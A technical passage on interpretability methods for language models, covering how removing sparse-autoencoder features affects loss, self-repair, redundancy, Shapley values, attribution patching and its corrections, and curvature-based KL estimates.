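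Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, saw the same effect when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, sometimes more than making up for the loss. They attributed perhaps 30% of it to the final normalization, in which the model divides h by a number proportional to h's length before computing the logits. Removing a component usually shortens h, so the divisor shrinks and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and the smaller divisor enlarges the rest by 2%. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

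Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later layers carry on as before when a feature is damaged, rather than switching on a backup. They gave four language models pairs of true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of its verdict. They then changed these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement, and measured what 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. Of the 81, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on after damage should contribute nothing extra until much of the signal has gone. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, which oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens.

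Whether the ablation effect is accurate depends on which explanation is correct. Suppose a feature directly adds 0.5 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. If a counterweight was already subtracting 0.3 before the removal, the feature's net contribution in the intact network was 0.2, and the ablation effect is right. If a backup added 0.3 only after the removal, the feature was contributing 0.5, and the ablation effect understates it. Ahmad and colleagues make a good case for counterweights on their task, but they chose directions linked to words for truth and falsity. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair on ordinary text was unlikely to have a single explanation, and their results are hard to reduce to one. None of these studies removed SAE features, so it is also unclear how much self-repair affects those.

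### Features that duplicate or cancel each other

Suppose two features both indicate that a passage is in French, and a later layer raises the probability of French words if at least one of them is on. Each feature has an ablation effect of zero, because removing it alone does not change the loss, but removing both raises the loss by 0.4 nats. If the later layer instead needs both features, removing either one raises the loss by 0.4 nats, and so does removing both. Adding the two ablation effects would then count the same benefit twice.

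*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a possible case of redundancy in GPT-2, on the task of naming the recipient. Removing a feature for a particular name lowered the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where that name was correct. With fifteen such features removed at once, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. This is limited evidence of redundancy, because a model that prefers the right answer by several logits can lose 0.67 without making a mistake. Also, each feature responds to a particular name, so removing fifteen may take away only one or two that matter on any given prompt.

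Removing a group of features together reveals redundancy within the group. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports such tests for 12 combinations of task and SAE type. Accuracy fell by 4 to 82 percentage points, always more than when the researchers removed the same number of other features with similar activity. But these tests do not show which features within a group matter.

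Features can also cancel each other. Suppose h = (5.6, 0), and an SAE represents it with two features of strength 10 in the directions (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96). Their contributions are (2.8, 9.6) and (2.8, −9.6), and the large second components cancel. Removing just one feature moves h by 10, which is farther than the 5.6 it moves when both are removed. Removing one also leaves h with a large component in a direction where it normally has none, so the later layers receive an activation unlike any they received in training.

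Delisle and Tan found that this happens in practice. In the middle of GPT-2, 97% of the variance of the activations lies along a single direction, because a few positions have enormous values. Their SAEs represented this direction with several dozen partly cancelling features. The 50 largest ablation effects of individual features summed to 4.8 nats, but removing 455 features together, including most of these 50, raised the loss by only 2.4 nats. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant direction, they reproduced 97% of the original effects. So the large effects came almost entirely from breaking the cancellation, rather than from losing the dominant direction.

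### Shapley values

One answer to redundancy comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort in 1953. Applied to features, it means removing them one after another in a random order and noting how much the loss rises when feature i goes. Its Shapley value is the average of this rise over all possible orders. If v(S) is the rise in loss after the removal of a set of features S, and there are n features in all, then

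φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

Removing either of the two duplicate French features first leaves the loss unchanged, and then removing the other raises it by 0.4 nats. Each is removed first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2. Shapley values always add up to the effect of removing all the features, which ablation effects generally do not. However, the values are also 0.2 each if the later layer needs both features, because removing either one then raises the loss by 0.4 nats and removing the other has no further effect. Shapley values therefore divide the credit sensibly but don't show whether the network could do without one of the features. They also depend on the SAE. If a larger SAE splits the same information among ten interchangeable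 features, each gets 0.04.

The exact calculation needs the loss for every possible set of features. With 69 features active on a token, as in the GPT-2 SAE described earlier, there are about 6 × 10^20 sets. Sampling random orders is feasible, but 200 orders would take 13,800 runs for that one token, compared with 69 for the ordinary ablation effects. A more basic problem, which more runs do not solve, is that about half of the features are already gone at a typical step of a random order, so many measurements come from a badly damaged network with activations it would never normally produce.

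### Causal importance in parameter decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) handles combinations of removals differently, by dividing up the network's weights instead of its activations. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. On each input x, subcomponent c has a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1, which is the smallest factor by which one can multiply it without changing the network's output. If the causal importance is 0.3, one can multiply the subcomponent by anything from 0.3 to 1. At 0, one can remove it completely, and at 1, one has to keep all of it.

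Testing every combination of removals would be impossible, so the method trains the subcomponents together with small networks that predict g_c(x). In each training step, it multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between g_c(x) and 1 and compares the output with that of the original network. A penalty pushes all causal importances toward zero, but differences in the output push them back up for subcomponents that the output depends on. Another term in the loss keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

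Two interchangeable subcomponents cannot both have a causal importance of 0, because some draws of the random multipliers would remove most of both and change the output. The solution with the lowest penalty gives one of them, chosen arbitrarily, a causal importance of 1 and the other 0. Two subcomponents that cancel each other both get a causal importance of 1, even though removing them together would change nothing.

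Bushnaq and colleagues checked the method on toy models of superposition, where the right answer is known. In a model with five features in two dimensions, the method found one subcomponent for each feature. Each subcomponent matched its feature's column of W in direction and was within about 1% of the column's length.

Causal importance indicates whether the network needs a subcomponent on a given input, not how much the loss would rise without it. A subcomponent that lowers the loss by 0.5 nats and one that lowers it by 0.05 can both have a causal importance of 1. The strength of the penalty determines how small an effect still counts. Average causal importance over many inputs is therefore closer to a measure of how often the network uses a subcomponent than to an ablation effect.

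Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues made the method stricter in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) by adding a search for the most damaging multipliers that the causal importances allow. They applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 had a causal importance above zero at each position. Keeping only those raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94 nats, so the thousands of subcomponents rated unimportant had together been reducing the loss by 0.23 nats.

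The search also found combinations that did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320 steps, by which point the output was useless. The researchers do not think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an adversary can add up many small amounts of interference that would never normally occur together. But this leaves no clear rule for which combinations of removals should count, and that choice determines which subcomponents are important.

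### Effects measured in language models

Few studies measure how removing each feature in an SAE affects the loss. Delisle and Tan did so for nine models, testing only features that were active on more than about 1 token in 1,000. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of each model, with four times as many features as the layer had dimensions and 64 features active per token. They then removed one feature at a time and averaged the rise in loss over roughly 33,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

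The table gives the average per-token effect of the 50 features with the largest effects, first among all tested features and then after excluding those that partly align with the dominant direction. It also gives the share of the top 50 that had a close match in an SAE trained on the same data from a different random start.

| Model | Features tested | Top 50, nats | Matched | Top 50 without aligned features, nats | Matched |
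|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2,962 | 0.097 | 6% | 0.013 | 78% |
| Pythia-70M | 2,016 | 0.037 | 48% | 0.025 | 82% |
| Pythia-160M | 3,046 | 0.069 | 13% | 0.018 | 87% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6,552 | 0.054 | 6% | 0.006 | 90% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9,107 | 0.040 | 4% | 0.005 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9,795 | 0.017 | 40% | 0.007 | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,098 | 0.110 | 6% | 0.018 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7,501 | 0.016 | 87% | 0.009 | 96% |
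| Gemma-2-9B | 9,603 | 0.018 | 92% | 0.015 | 92% |

In most of these models, the features with the largest ablation effects were specific to one SAE training run. In GPT-2, only about 3 of the top 50 had a match in another run, compared with 23 of 50 features chosen at random. Excluding the aligned features, which were at most 4% of those tested, largely fixed the problem and reduced the average effect of the top 50 in GPT-2 by almost 90%.

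The corrected effects are small, ranging from 0.005 to 0.025 nats, so removing one of a model's 50 most important features typically lowers the probability of the right token by 0.5% to 2.5% of its value. The effects shrink as the Pythia models get larger, but the SAEs grow along with the models, so this may only mean that the same computation is spread over more features.

The choice of replacement also affects which features rank highest. With values drawn at random from all of a feature's activations, including the zeros, 4% of GPT-2's top 50 features had a match in another run. The figure was 83% when Delisle and Tan left the zeros alone and replaced each positive activation only with another positive activation of the same feature. This method keeps every feature on where it should be on, so it is less likely to upset a cancellation, but it measures whether the exact activation value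 matters rather than whether the feature itself matters.

Two features that point in nearly the same direction can still have different effects when ablated. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) paired each feature of an SAE for an image model with its best counterpart from another training run and removed each in turn. The two removals changed the model's output in nearly the same way for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE.

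Rankings by per-token effect also leave out rare features almost by definition. To reach the corrected top-50 average in Pythia-6.9B, a feature that is active on 1 token in 10,000 would have to reduce the loss by 50 nats each time it is active. Guessing uniformly among fifty thousand tokens gives a loss of only about 11 nats per token, so a feature could reduce the loss that much on a single prediction only if the model would be confidently wrong without it.

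Removing a feature at a single occurrence can still have a large effect. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, selected features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B that promote or respond to a group of related tokens, such as variants of "trust". They removed each feature on the prompt that activated it most strongly. The logit of the token most closely linked to the feature changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing other features of matched size at the same position changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. These tests used the most favorable conditions and measured one chosen token, which need not be the correct next one, so the results cannot be converted into nats of loss.

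## Estimating removal from gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of ablating every feature from a single run and its gradients, instead of running the model once for each feature. It assumes that the loss changes in proportion to the change in the activation. The estimates are often good for individual predictions, but when averaged over a network's training text, they can be zero for parts of the network that matter a great deal.

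### The first-order estimate

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each number in h increases. For a small change δ in the activation, the first-order Taylor expansion of the loss is

L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + δ·g

Removing feature i changes h by δ = −a_i d_i, so the estimated effect is

Δ̂_i = −a_i d_i·g

In the earlier example, h = 2(1, 0) + 5(0.6, 0.8). Suppose g = (−0.03, 0.01). The estimate for feature 1 is −2 × (−0.03) = 0.06 nats. For feature 2, d_2·g = 0.6 × (−0.03) + 0.8 × 0.01 = −0.01, so the estimate is −5 × (−0.01) = 0.05 nats.

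The gradient g is the same for every feature, and only a_i and d_i differ. A single backward pass computes g at every position by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the loss toward the input, as in training. This pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, and each feature then requires only one dot product. Exact ablation has to rerun the later layers for each feature, because removing a different feature gives them a different activation to process.

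If the loss is summed over all positions in a text, the gradient at one position includes effects on later predictions. Adding up a feature's estimates over all positions and dividing by the number of tokens therefore gives its estimated effect per token, including effects such as that of a plural subject on the prediction of a verb several words later.

Replacing the feature's strength with another value a′ changes the estimate to (a′ − a_i) d_i·g. If a′ comes from a second prompt, scoring every component takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculated in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Without the gradient estimate, each would need its own forward pass. The reduction in forward passes is smaller for SAE features on a single prompt, because most are inactive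 and removing them has no effect.

### Saturation and cancellation

The first-order estimate assumes that the slope at the current activation stays constant, but removing a feature can move the activation far enough to change the slope. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways this hides important components.

Saturation is one source of error in the gradient estimate. An attention head turns a score for each earlier position into a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If there are two positions and the first scores 6 higher than the second, the first gets a weight of 0.9975. Suppose that removing a feature changes the difference to −6. The weight then falls to 0.0025, a drop of almost 1. The first-order estimate is a drop of only 0.03, because the weight started so close to its maximum that its slope was 0.0025 per unit of score, and the difference changed by 12.

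The other is cancellation between a direct effect and an indirect effect through later layers. Suppose that removing a component raises the loss by 1.00 nats directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a net increase of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Counterweights in later layers, like those Ahmad and colleagues found, make such errors likely.

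Underestimating a component's importance is a bigger problem than overestimating it. A researcher can ablate the components with the highest estimates and discard those that turn out not to matter, but finding an important component with a low estimate could require ablating every component.

### Repairs

#### Integrated gradients

The total change in the loss equals the slope added up along the whole path from the original activation to the altered one. Integrated gradients approximate this sum:

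1. Divide the removal into m equal steps, so that the feature's strength falls gradually from a_i to 0.
2. Run the later layers from the altered activation at each step and compute the gradient there.
3. Average the m gradients.
4. Take the dot product of this average with −a_i d_i.

As a formula,

Δ̂_i = −a_i d_i · (1/m) Σ_k g(h − (k/m) a_i d_i), for k from 1 to m

Suppose each unit of a feature's strength lowers the loss by 0.2 nats up to a strength of 2.5 and has no effect above that. Removing the feature when its strength is 5 raises the loss by 0.5 nats, but the slope at 5 is zero, so the first-order estimate is zero too. With five steps, the slopes at strengths 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 are 0, 0, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. Their average is −0.12, so removing all 5 units gives an estimated increase of 0.6 nats. More steps bring the estimate closer to 0.5.

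The drawback is that each feature needs its own m backward passes, because its removal follows its own path. Removing all features gradually at the same time would let them share the passes, but each feature's gradients would then come from a network in which the other features are also being removed. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu et al., 2024) reduces the computation by averaging the gradients from only the two ends of the path. This estimate is exact when the slope changes at a constant rate.

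#### Repairs for attention and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues corrected for attention saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly and applying the first-order estimate only to the computation after them. Doing this for all the attention heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

To handle cancellation, the method repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Suppose the network in the cancellation example has 12 layers. The estimate is 1.00 when the method blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, 0.01 when it blocks any of ten others, and 0 when it blocks the component's own layer. The method divides the sum by 11 rather than 12 to make up for the zero, which gives 0.10. This matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence (24 layers would give 0.05), but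 the component no longer looks negligible.

In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than alternatives such as altering random groups of components. AtP\*, the version with both repairs, did better still. Kramár and colleagues tested only how well the methods rank components, not how closely the estimates match the true effects.

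#### Relevance rules

Relevance patching, a method from 2025, still uses a single backward pass but replaces gradients with other coefficients, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) explain in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. A typical relevance rule replaces the slope of a nonlinearity with the ratio of its output to its input. For the saturated feature in the example, an input of 5 lowers the loss by 0.5 nats, so the ratio is 0.1 nats per unit and the estimate is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 nats, which is correct.

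This rule works differently when features duplicate each other. If a second feature adds another 5 to the same input, the total is 10 and the ratio is 0.05, so each feature gets an estimate of 0.25 nats, even though removing either one alone would change nothing. The rule splits the credit as the Shapley value does, which may be useful but does not estimate the ablation effect.

#### Second-order terms

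The next term of the Taylor expansion accounts for the change in slope:

Δ̂_i = −a_i d_i·g + ½ a_i² d_iᵀ H d_i

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to h. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compute the second-order term without building this matrix, by differentiating δ·g once more. This takes one extra backward pass for each component. To save compute, they correct only the components whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order estimate. On GPT-2, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

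Most of the relevant curvature comes from the later layers. When Zhang and Wang corrected the estimate using only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, far larger than with no correction.

A single second-order step does not help with the saturated feature above, because the curvature at a strength of 5 is zero as well. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the change into several steps and apply the correction at each one. With K steps, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

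### How the methods compare

Zhang and Wang tested these methods by replacing the outputs of attention heads with their outputs on an altered prompt and measuring the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. It covers six of their fourteen combinations of model and task.

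| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, naming the recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, naming the recipient | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, naming the recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
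| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

Five second-order steps and ten steps of integrated gradients take the same number of backward passes and perform about equally well. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more, and they did not run the method on models of that size. A single second-order step can overshoot, as it did for Pythia-410M on the task of naming the recipient.

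On factual recall, all the methods had large errors. Integrated gradients become exact with enough steps, so either ten steps were far too few or something other than curvature caused the errors. The altered prompts for this task contained a random token, which may have shifted the activations unusually far.

Zhang and Wang also tested GIM, a recent method that changes how gradients pass through attention and normalization. It was less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. However, GIM was designed for a different goal, the one used in the 2025 benchmark MIB, which scores how faithfully a selected set of connections reproduces the model's behavior. A method can be good at finding such a set but poor at estimating the effect of each component.

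Averaging over many prompts does not necessarily remove the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error, and that a component's error tended to have the same sign across prompts. To correct the averages, they measured the effects exactly on some prompts and added each component's average error on those prompts to its estimate. This reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall. In Gemma-2-9B, a similar correction within a single prompt, based on a sample of exactly measured neurons, gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same compute to check the largest estimates.

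### Attribution graphs

Researchers also use gradients to estimate how features affect each other. An attribution graph connects the features of one SAE to those of an SAE at a later layer, and each connection is the derivative of the later feature's score with respect to the earlier feature's strength.

Such a graph can miss changes in which features are active, and none of the repairs addresses this. Many newer SAEs follow a TopK rule, which keeps the k features with the largest scores and sets the rest to zero. One set of public SAEs for Pythia-70M keeps 16 of 32,768. A slight change in the scores can push a feature past the cutoff, so its strength jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff value. The usual graph misses these jumps because it keeps the original selection.

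Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs. Removing one feature changed which features TopK selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in strengths. Li's alternative to the usual attribution graph adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then applies the TopK rule again. On one Pythia-70M pair, this reduced the median prediction error from 74% to 12% of the size of the true change. For a pair of SAEs with an ordinary ReLU, where strengths rise smoothly from zero, the usual graph's error was only 7.5%.

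The new selection predicted feature strengths better than the old one but predicted the model's output less accurately. Li inserted the predicted strengths into the model and compared the resulting preference for a singular or plural verb with the preference after the actual removal. The average error was 0.285 logits with the new selection and 0.146 with the old one. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237. When features enter or leave the selection, the SAE's approximation of h jumps by more than h does, and a change in the error term ε cancels the excess. Li's test held ε fixed, so the excess remained.

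This is a reason to estimate a feature's effect on the loss by differentiating the loss directly, without passing through a second SAE. Li also found that exact recomputation was faster than the improved graph. The 48 interventions at a typical position took 2.9 milliseconds on a data-center GPU with exact recomputation, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the graph.

### Why the average vanishes after training

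Attribution patching has a further limit when it is used to measure effects on the average training loss. This limit is easiest to derive for a neuron. Suppose a neuron has activation n on some token and adds n w to h, where w is its vector of output weights. The estimated effect of removing the neuron on that token is −n w·g.

Changing w by a small amount changes h by n times that amount, so the gradient of the token's loss with respect to w is n g. The average estimate is therefore

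average of (−n w·g) = −w · average of (n g) = −w·∂L/∂w

where L is now the average loss over the training text. Once training has converged, no small change in w lowers L, so ∂L/∂w is zero. The average estimate is then zero for every neuron, whether or not the network depends on it.

Suppose we multiply a neuron's output by c, and the average loss is 3 + 0.02(1 − c)² nats. The loss is lowest at the trained value, c = 1, where the slope is zero. Removing the neuron means setting c to 0, which raises the loss by 0.02 nats, but the first-order estimate is zero. Integrated gradients and the second-order term both give 0.02 because they account for the change in slope between c = 1 and c = 0.

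In practice, the average is rarely zero. Many networks train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², training converges where ∂L/∂w = −λw, and the average estimate is λ‖w‖². The estimate then ranks neurons by the size of their output weights, which is no better as a measure of importance. The average can also differ from zero because training usually stops before convergence. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that gradients were rarely zero in trained image networks, and that including the first-order terms improved the choice of what to delete.

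Researchers who prune networks, deleting parts to make them smaller, have known about this problem for decades. Optimal Brain Damage (1990) assumes that the first-order term is zero and uses the second-order term. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov et al., 2016) instead takes the absolute value of the first-order estimate on each example before averaging. If a neuron's estimates are 0.1 on half the examples and −0.1 on the rest, their average is 0 but their average absolute value is 0.1. For estimates that follow a bell curve around zero, the average absolute value is about 0.8 standard deviations.

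Molchanov and colleagues found that absolute values worked better for pruning, but absolute values measure how strongly the loss responds to the neuron in either direction, not how much the neuron lowers the loss on average. Kramár and colleagues also average absolute values over prompts, so their scores need not be zero either and have the same limitation.

#### SAE features

The average estimate need not be zero for an SAE feature, because the network has no single weight vector that training could adjust to scale the feature's contribution, a_i d_i, on every input without changing anything else. Many weights in earlier layers jointly produce a_i d_i, and the SAE computes a_i with a ReLU or TopK rule that is not part of the network.

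Convergence still removes much of the average. The condition for neurons holds in every direction, so the average of n g is zero for each neuron in the last layer before h. If a feature's strength a_i were a fixed weighted sum of those neurons' activations, its average first-order estimate would also be zero. In general, a_i is the best such sum plus a remainder, and only the remainder contributes to the average. This remainder has no clear connection to how much the feature lowers the loss.

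### Predicting the effect on chosen answers

Attribution patching does much better in a study of SAE features by Guo, Li and Chen. They tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE, on tasks such as naming capitals, subtracting numbers and identifying the recipient in a sentence. They removed features one at a time and measured the change in the answer's log-probability.

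The table compares the gradient estimates with predictions from linear probes fitted to show how the answer's log-probability varies with the feature's strength across prompts. For each method, it gives the share of nonzero effects whose sign was predicted correctly and the average correlation between predicted and actual effects within a task.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
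|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The gradient estimates were less reliable for the size of the effect than for its sign, especially in the Gemma models. The probes did worse than chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. These probes read only the last position in the prompt, so they predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there. Probes that read an average over all positions mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient estimate for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model and the type of probe.

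#### Why activations are not enough

A probe can fit the data perfectly and still fail to show which features matter. Suppose two features always have the same strength, but the later layers use only the second. The first predicts the output as well as the second does, but removing it doesn't change the output.

Guo and colleagues proved more generally that data on activations and outputs do not determine the effect of an intervention unless one restricts what the later layers might compute. Suppose two prompts have activations (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the model's outputs are 1 and 2. The later layers might compute the first number, or the first number plus 100 times the second. Both fit the two prompts exactly. But adding 0.1 to the second number leaves the output unchanged in the first case and raises it by 10 in the second. No correlation, statistical test or probe that uses only these two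 prompts can distinguish the two cases.

The proof applies when an intervention moves the activation in a direction in which the observed activations do not vary. This was nearly always true in the experiments, where each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members and the activations had many more dimensions. More varied data would leave fewer such directions. A gradient avoids the problem because it comes from the network itself, and anyone with access to the weights can compute it.

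#### Why this is consistent with the vanishing average

Guo and colleagues predicted the log-probability of chosen answers on chosen prompts. Training makes the gradient of the average loss zero, but the gradients on individual prompts and tasks can still be large if they cancel out. For example, suppose a neuron's estimated effect is 0.09 nats on questions about languages, which make up 10% of the training text, and −0.01 nats on everything else. These average to 0.1 × 0.09 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0, but the estimate for language questions is well above zero and may be accurate.

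The figures of 91% to 97% also come from comparing predictions prompt by prompt, so effects of opposite sign on different prompts could not cancel. They are good evidence that gradients can predict how removing a feature changes a particular answer, but not that averaging the same estimates over the training text would rank features by how much they lower the loss.

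## Curvature, and the difference between changing the output and lowering the loss

Training drives the average slope of the loss toward zero, but the curvature remains. Curvature describes how fast the loss rises as the network moves away from its trained state. It multiplies the square of a change, much as the importance weight in the toy model multiplies a squared error. However, curvature does not reduce to one number per feature, and its most practical version measures how much a feature changes the predictions, not whether it improves them.

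### A multiplier on squared error

In the toy model, feature i adds I_i (x_i − x′_i)² to the loss. Differentiating this twice with respect to the readout x′_i gives 2I_i, so the importance weight is half a second derivative. One can compute a similar second derivative in a trained network, where nobody supplies the importance. Suppose the strength of feature i is off by a small error e, so that h becomes h + e d_i. By the second-order expansion from the previous section,

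L(h + e d_i) ≈ L(h) + e d_i·g + ½ e² d_iᵀ H d_i

where g is the gradient of the loss and H is its matrix of second derivatives. If the errors average to zero and have no connection to the slope, the middle term averages out. What remains is the squared error times ½ d_iᵀ H d_i.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, applied this reasoning to the weights of a network that read handwritten digits. They wanted to delete the weights that mattered least. Deleting weight u_k means changing it by −u_k, so they estimated the resulting rise in error as

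s_k = ½ h_kk u_k²

where h_kk is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.01 gets a score of 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 gets 0.125. The smaller weight matters about six times as much.

The formula assumes that training has converged, that terms beyond the second order are negligible, and that the effects of separate deletions add up. The network had 2,578 adjustable parameters, and the summed scores predicted the rise in error well for the first 800 or so deletions. After that the error rose faster than predicted. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this to interactions between the deleted weights and to higher-order terms.

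### The curvature of the KL divergence

On a single token, the loss can curve downward or upward, and its slope is usually not zero. The KL divergence from the original predictions is easier to work with because it is zero when h is unchanged and never negative, so its slope at that point is zero on every token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a first-order estimate of the KL divergence is therefore always zero, and the curvature is the first term that can be nonzero.

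To find this curvature, suppose an alteration adds a(x) to the logit of each token x. The probability p(x) becomes p(x)e^a(x)/Z, where Z = Σ_x p(x)e^a(x) keeps the sum at 1. Substituting this into the definition of KL gives

KL = ln Z − Σ_x p(x) a(x)

For small changes, ln Z is approximately the mean of a(x) plus half its variance, so

KL ≈ ½ Var_p(a)

Here Var_p(a) is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero, as it should, because the predictions don't change.

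In the earlier example, the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, "sofa" 0.4 and "roof" 0.1. Raising the logit of "mat" by 0.4 gives a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.04 and an estimated KL of 0.020 nats, which matches the exact value to three decimal places. The same change in a logit moves the predictions less when the token is improbable, so raising the logit of "roof" by 0.4 gives an estimate of only 0.007 nats, against an exact value of 0.008.

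The next step is to go from logits back to activations. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to h, and let U be the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. A small change δ in h then changes the logits by a = UJδ, and

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ, with G = Jᵀ Uᵀ F U J and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix of the predictions. It contains the variances and covariances in the formula for Var_p(a), and G expresses them in terms of h. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) derives the version for the final activation, where J is not needed. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) uses the general version.

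H equals G plus a term for the curvature of the later layers, because the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is F whichever token comes next. The extra term is proportional to the gap between the predicted probabilities and the token that actually followed, so it averages to zero for a model that is calibrated in every context.

For feature i, the multiplier on a squared error in its strength is

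½ d_iᵀ G d_i

and the estimated KL from removing the feature is a_i² times as much. Suppose that moving h one unit along d_i raises the logit of "mat" by 0.2 and changes nothing else. The multiplier is ½ × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.005 nats. Removing the feature at a strength of 3 should then give a KL of 9 × 0.005 = 0.045 nats, and the exact value is 0.044.

Like the toy importance weight I_i, the multiplier depends on the unit used to measure the feature's strength. The estimated KL from removal does not. Both the multiplier and the estimated KL vary from token to token because G does. Where the model is almost certain of the next token, F is close to zero and hardly any small change matters. A single multiplier for a feature is therefore an average over contexts, whereas I_i is the same on every input.

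#### Computing it and checking it

The direct method pushes d_i forward through the derivatives of the later layers and takes the variance of the resulting logit changes. It must do this for every feature, so it saves little compute over ablation. A second method needs less compute. It uses the fact that d_iᵀ G d_i is the average of (d_i·∇ln p(x))² over tokens x sampled from the model's own predictions, so each sampled token needs only one backward pass for all the features. Picozzi's fast version instead runs one backward pass for each of the most probable tokens.

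Picozzi tested the KL formula by making small changes to the activations of 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Removing an SAE feature is usually a larger change. In 303 removals in Pythia-410M, covering 57 features, predicted KL still had a rank correlation of 0.997 with measured KL, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength alone. This is strong evidence that the formula orders removals correctly, though a rank correlation does not test whether it predicts the size of their effects accurately.

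The formula can fail badly for large changes. When the logit of "mat" is raised by 4, the formula gives 2 nats, but the true KL is 1.33. For the saturated feature from the previous section, it gives zero. G leaves out the curvature of the later layers, which first appears in the third-order term. In a small test on four prompts, Picozzi found that including this curvature reduced the average error in that term by about 95%.

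### Why one weight per feature is not enough

Now suppose that every feature's strength has some error e_i, so that δ = Σ_i e_i d_i. The estimated KL is

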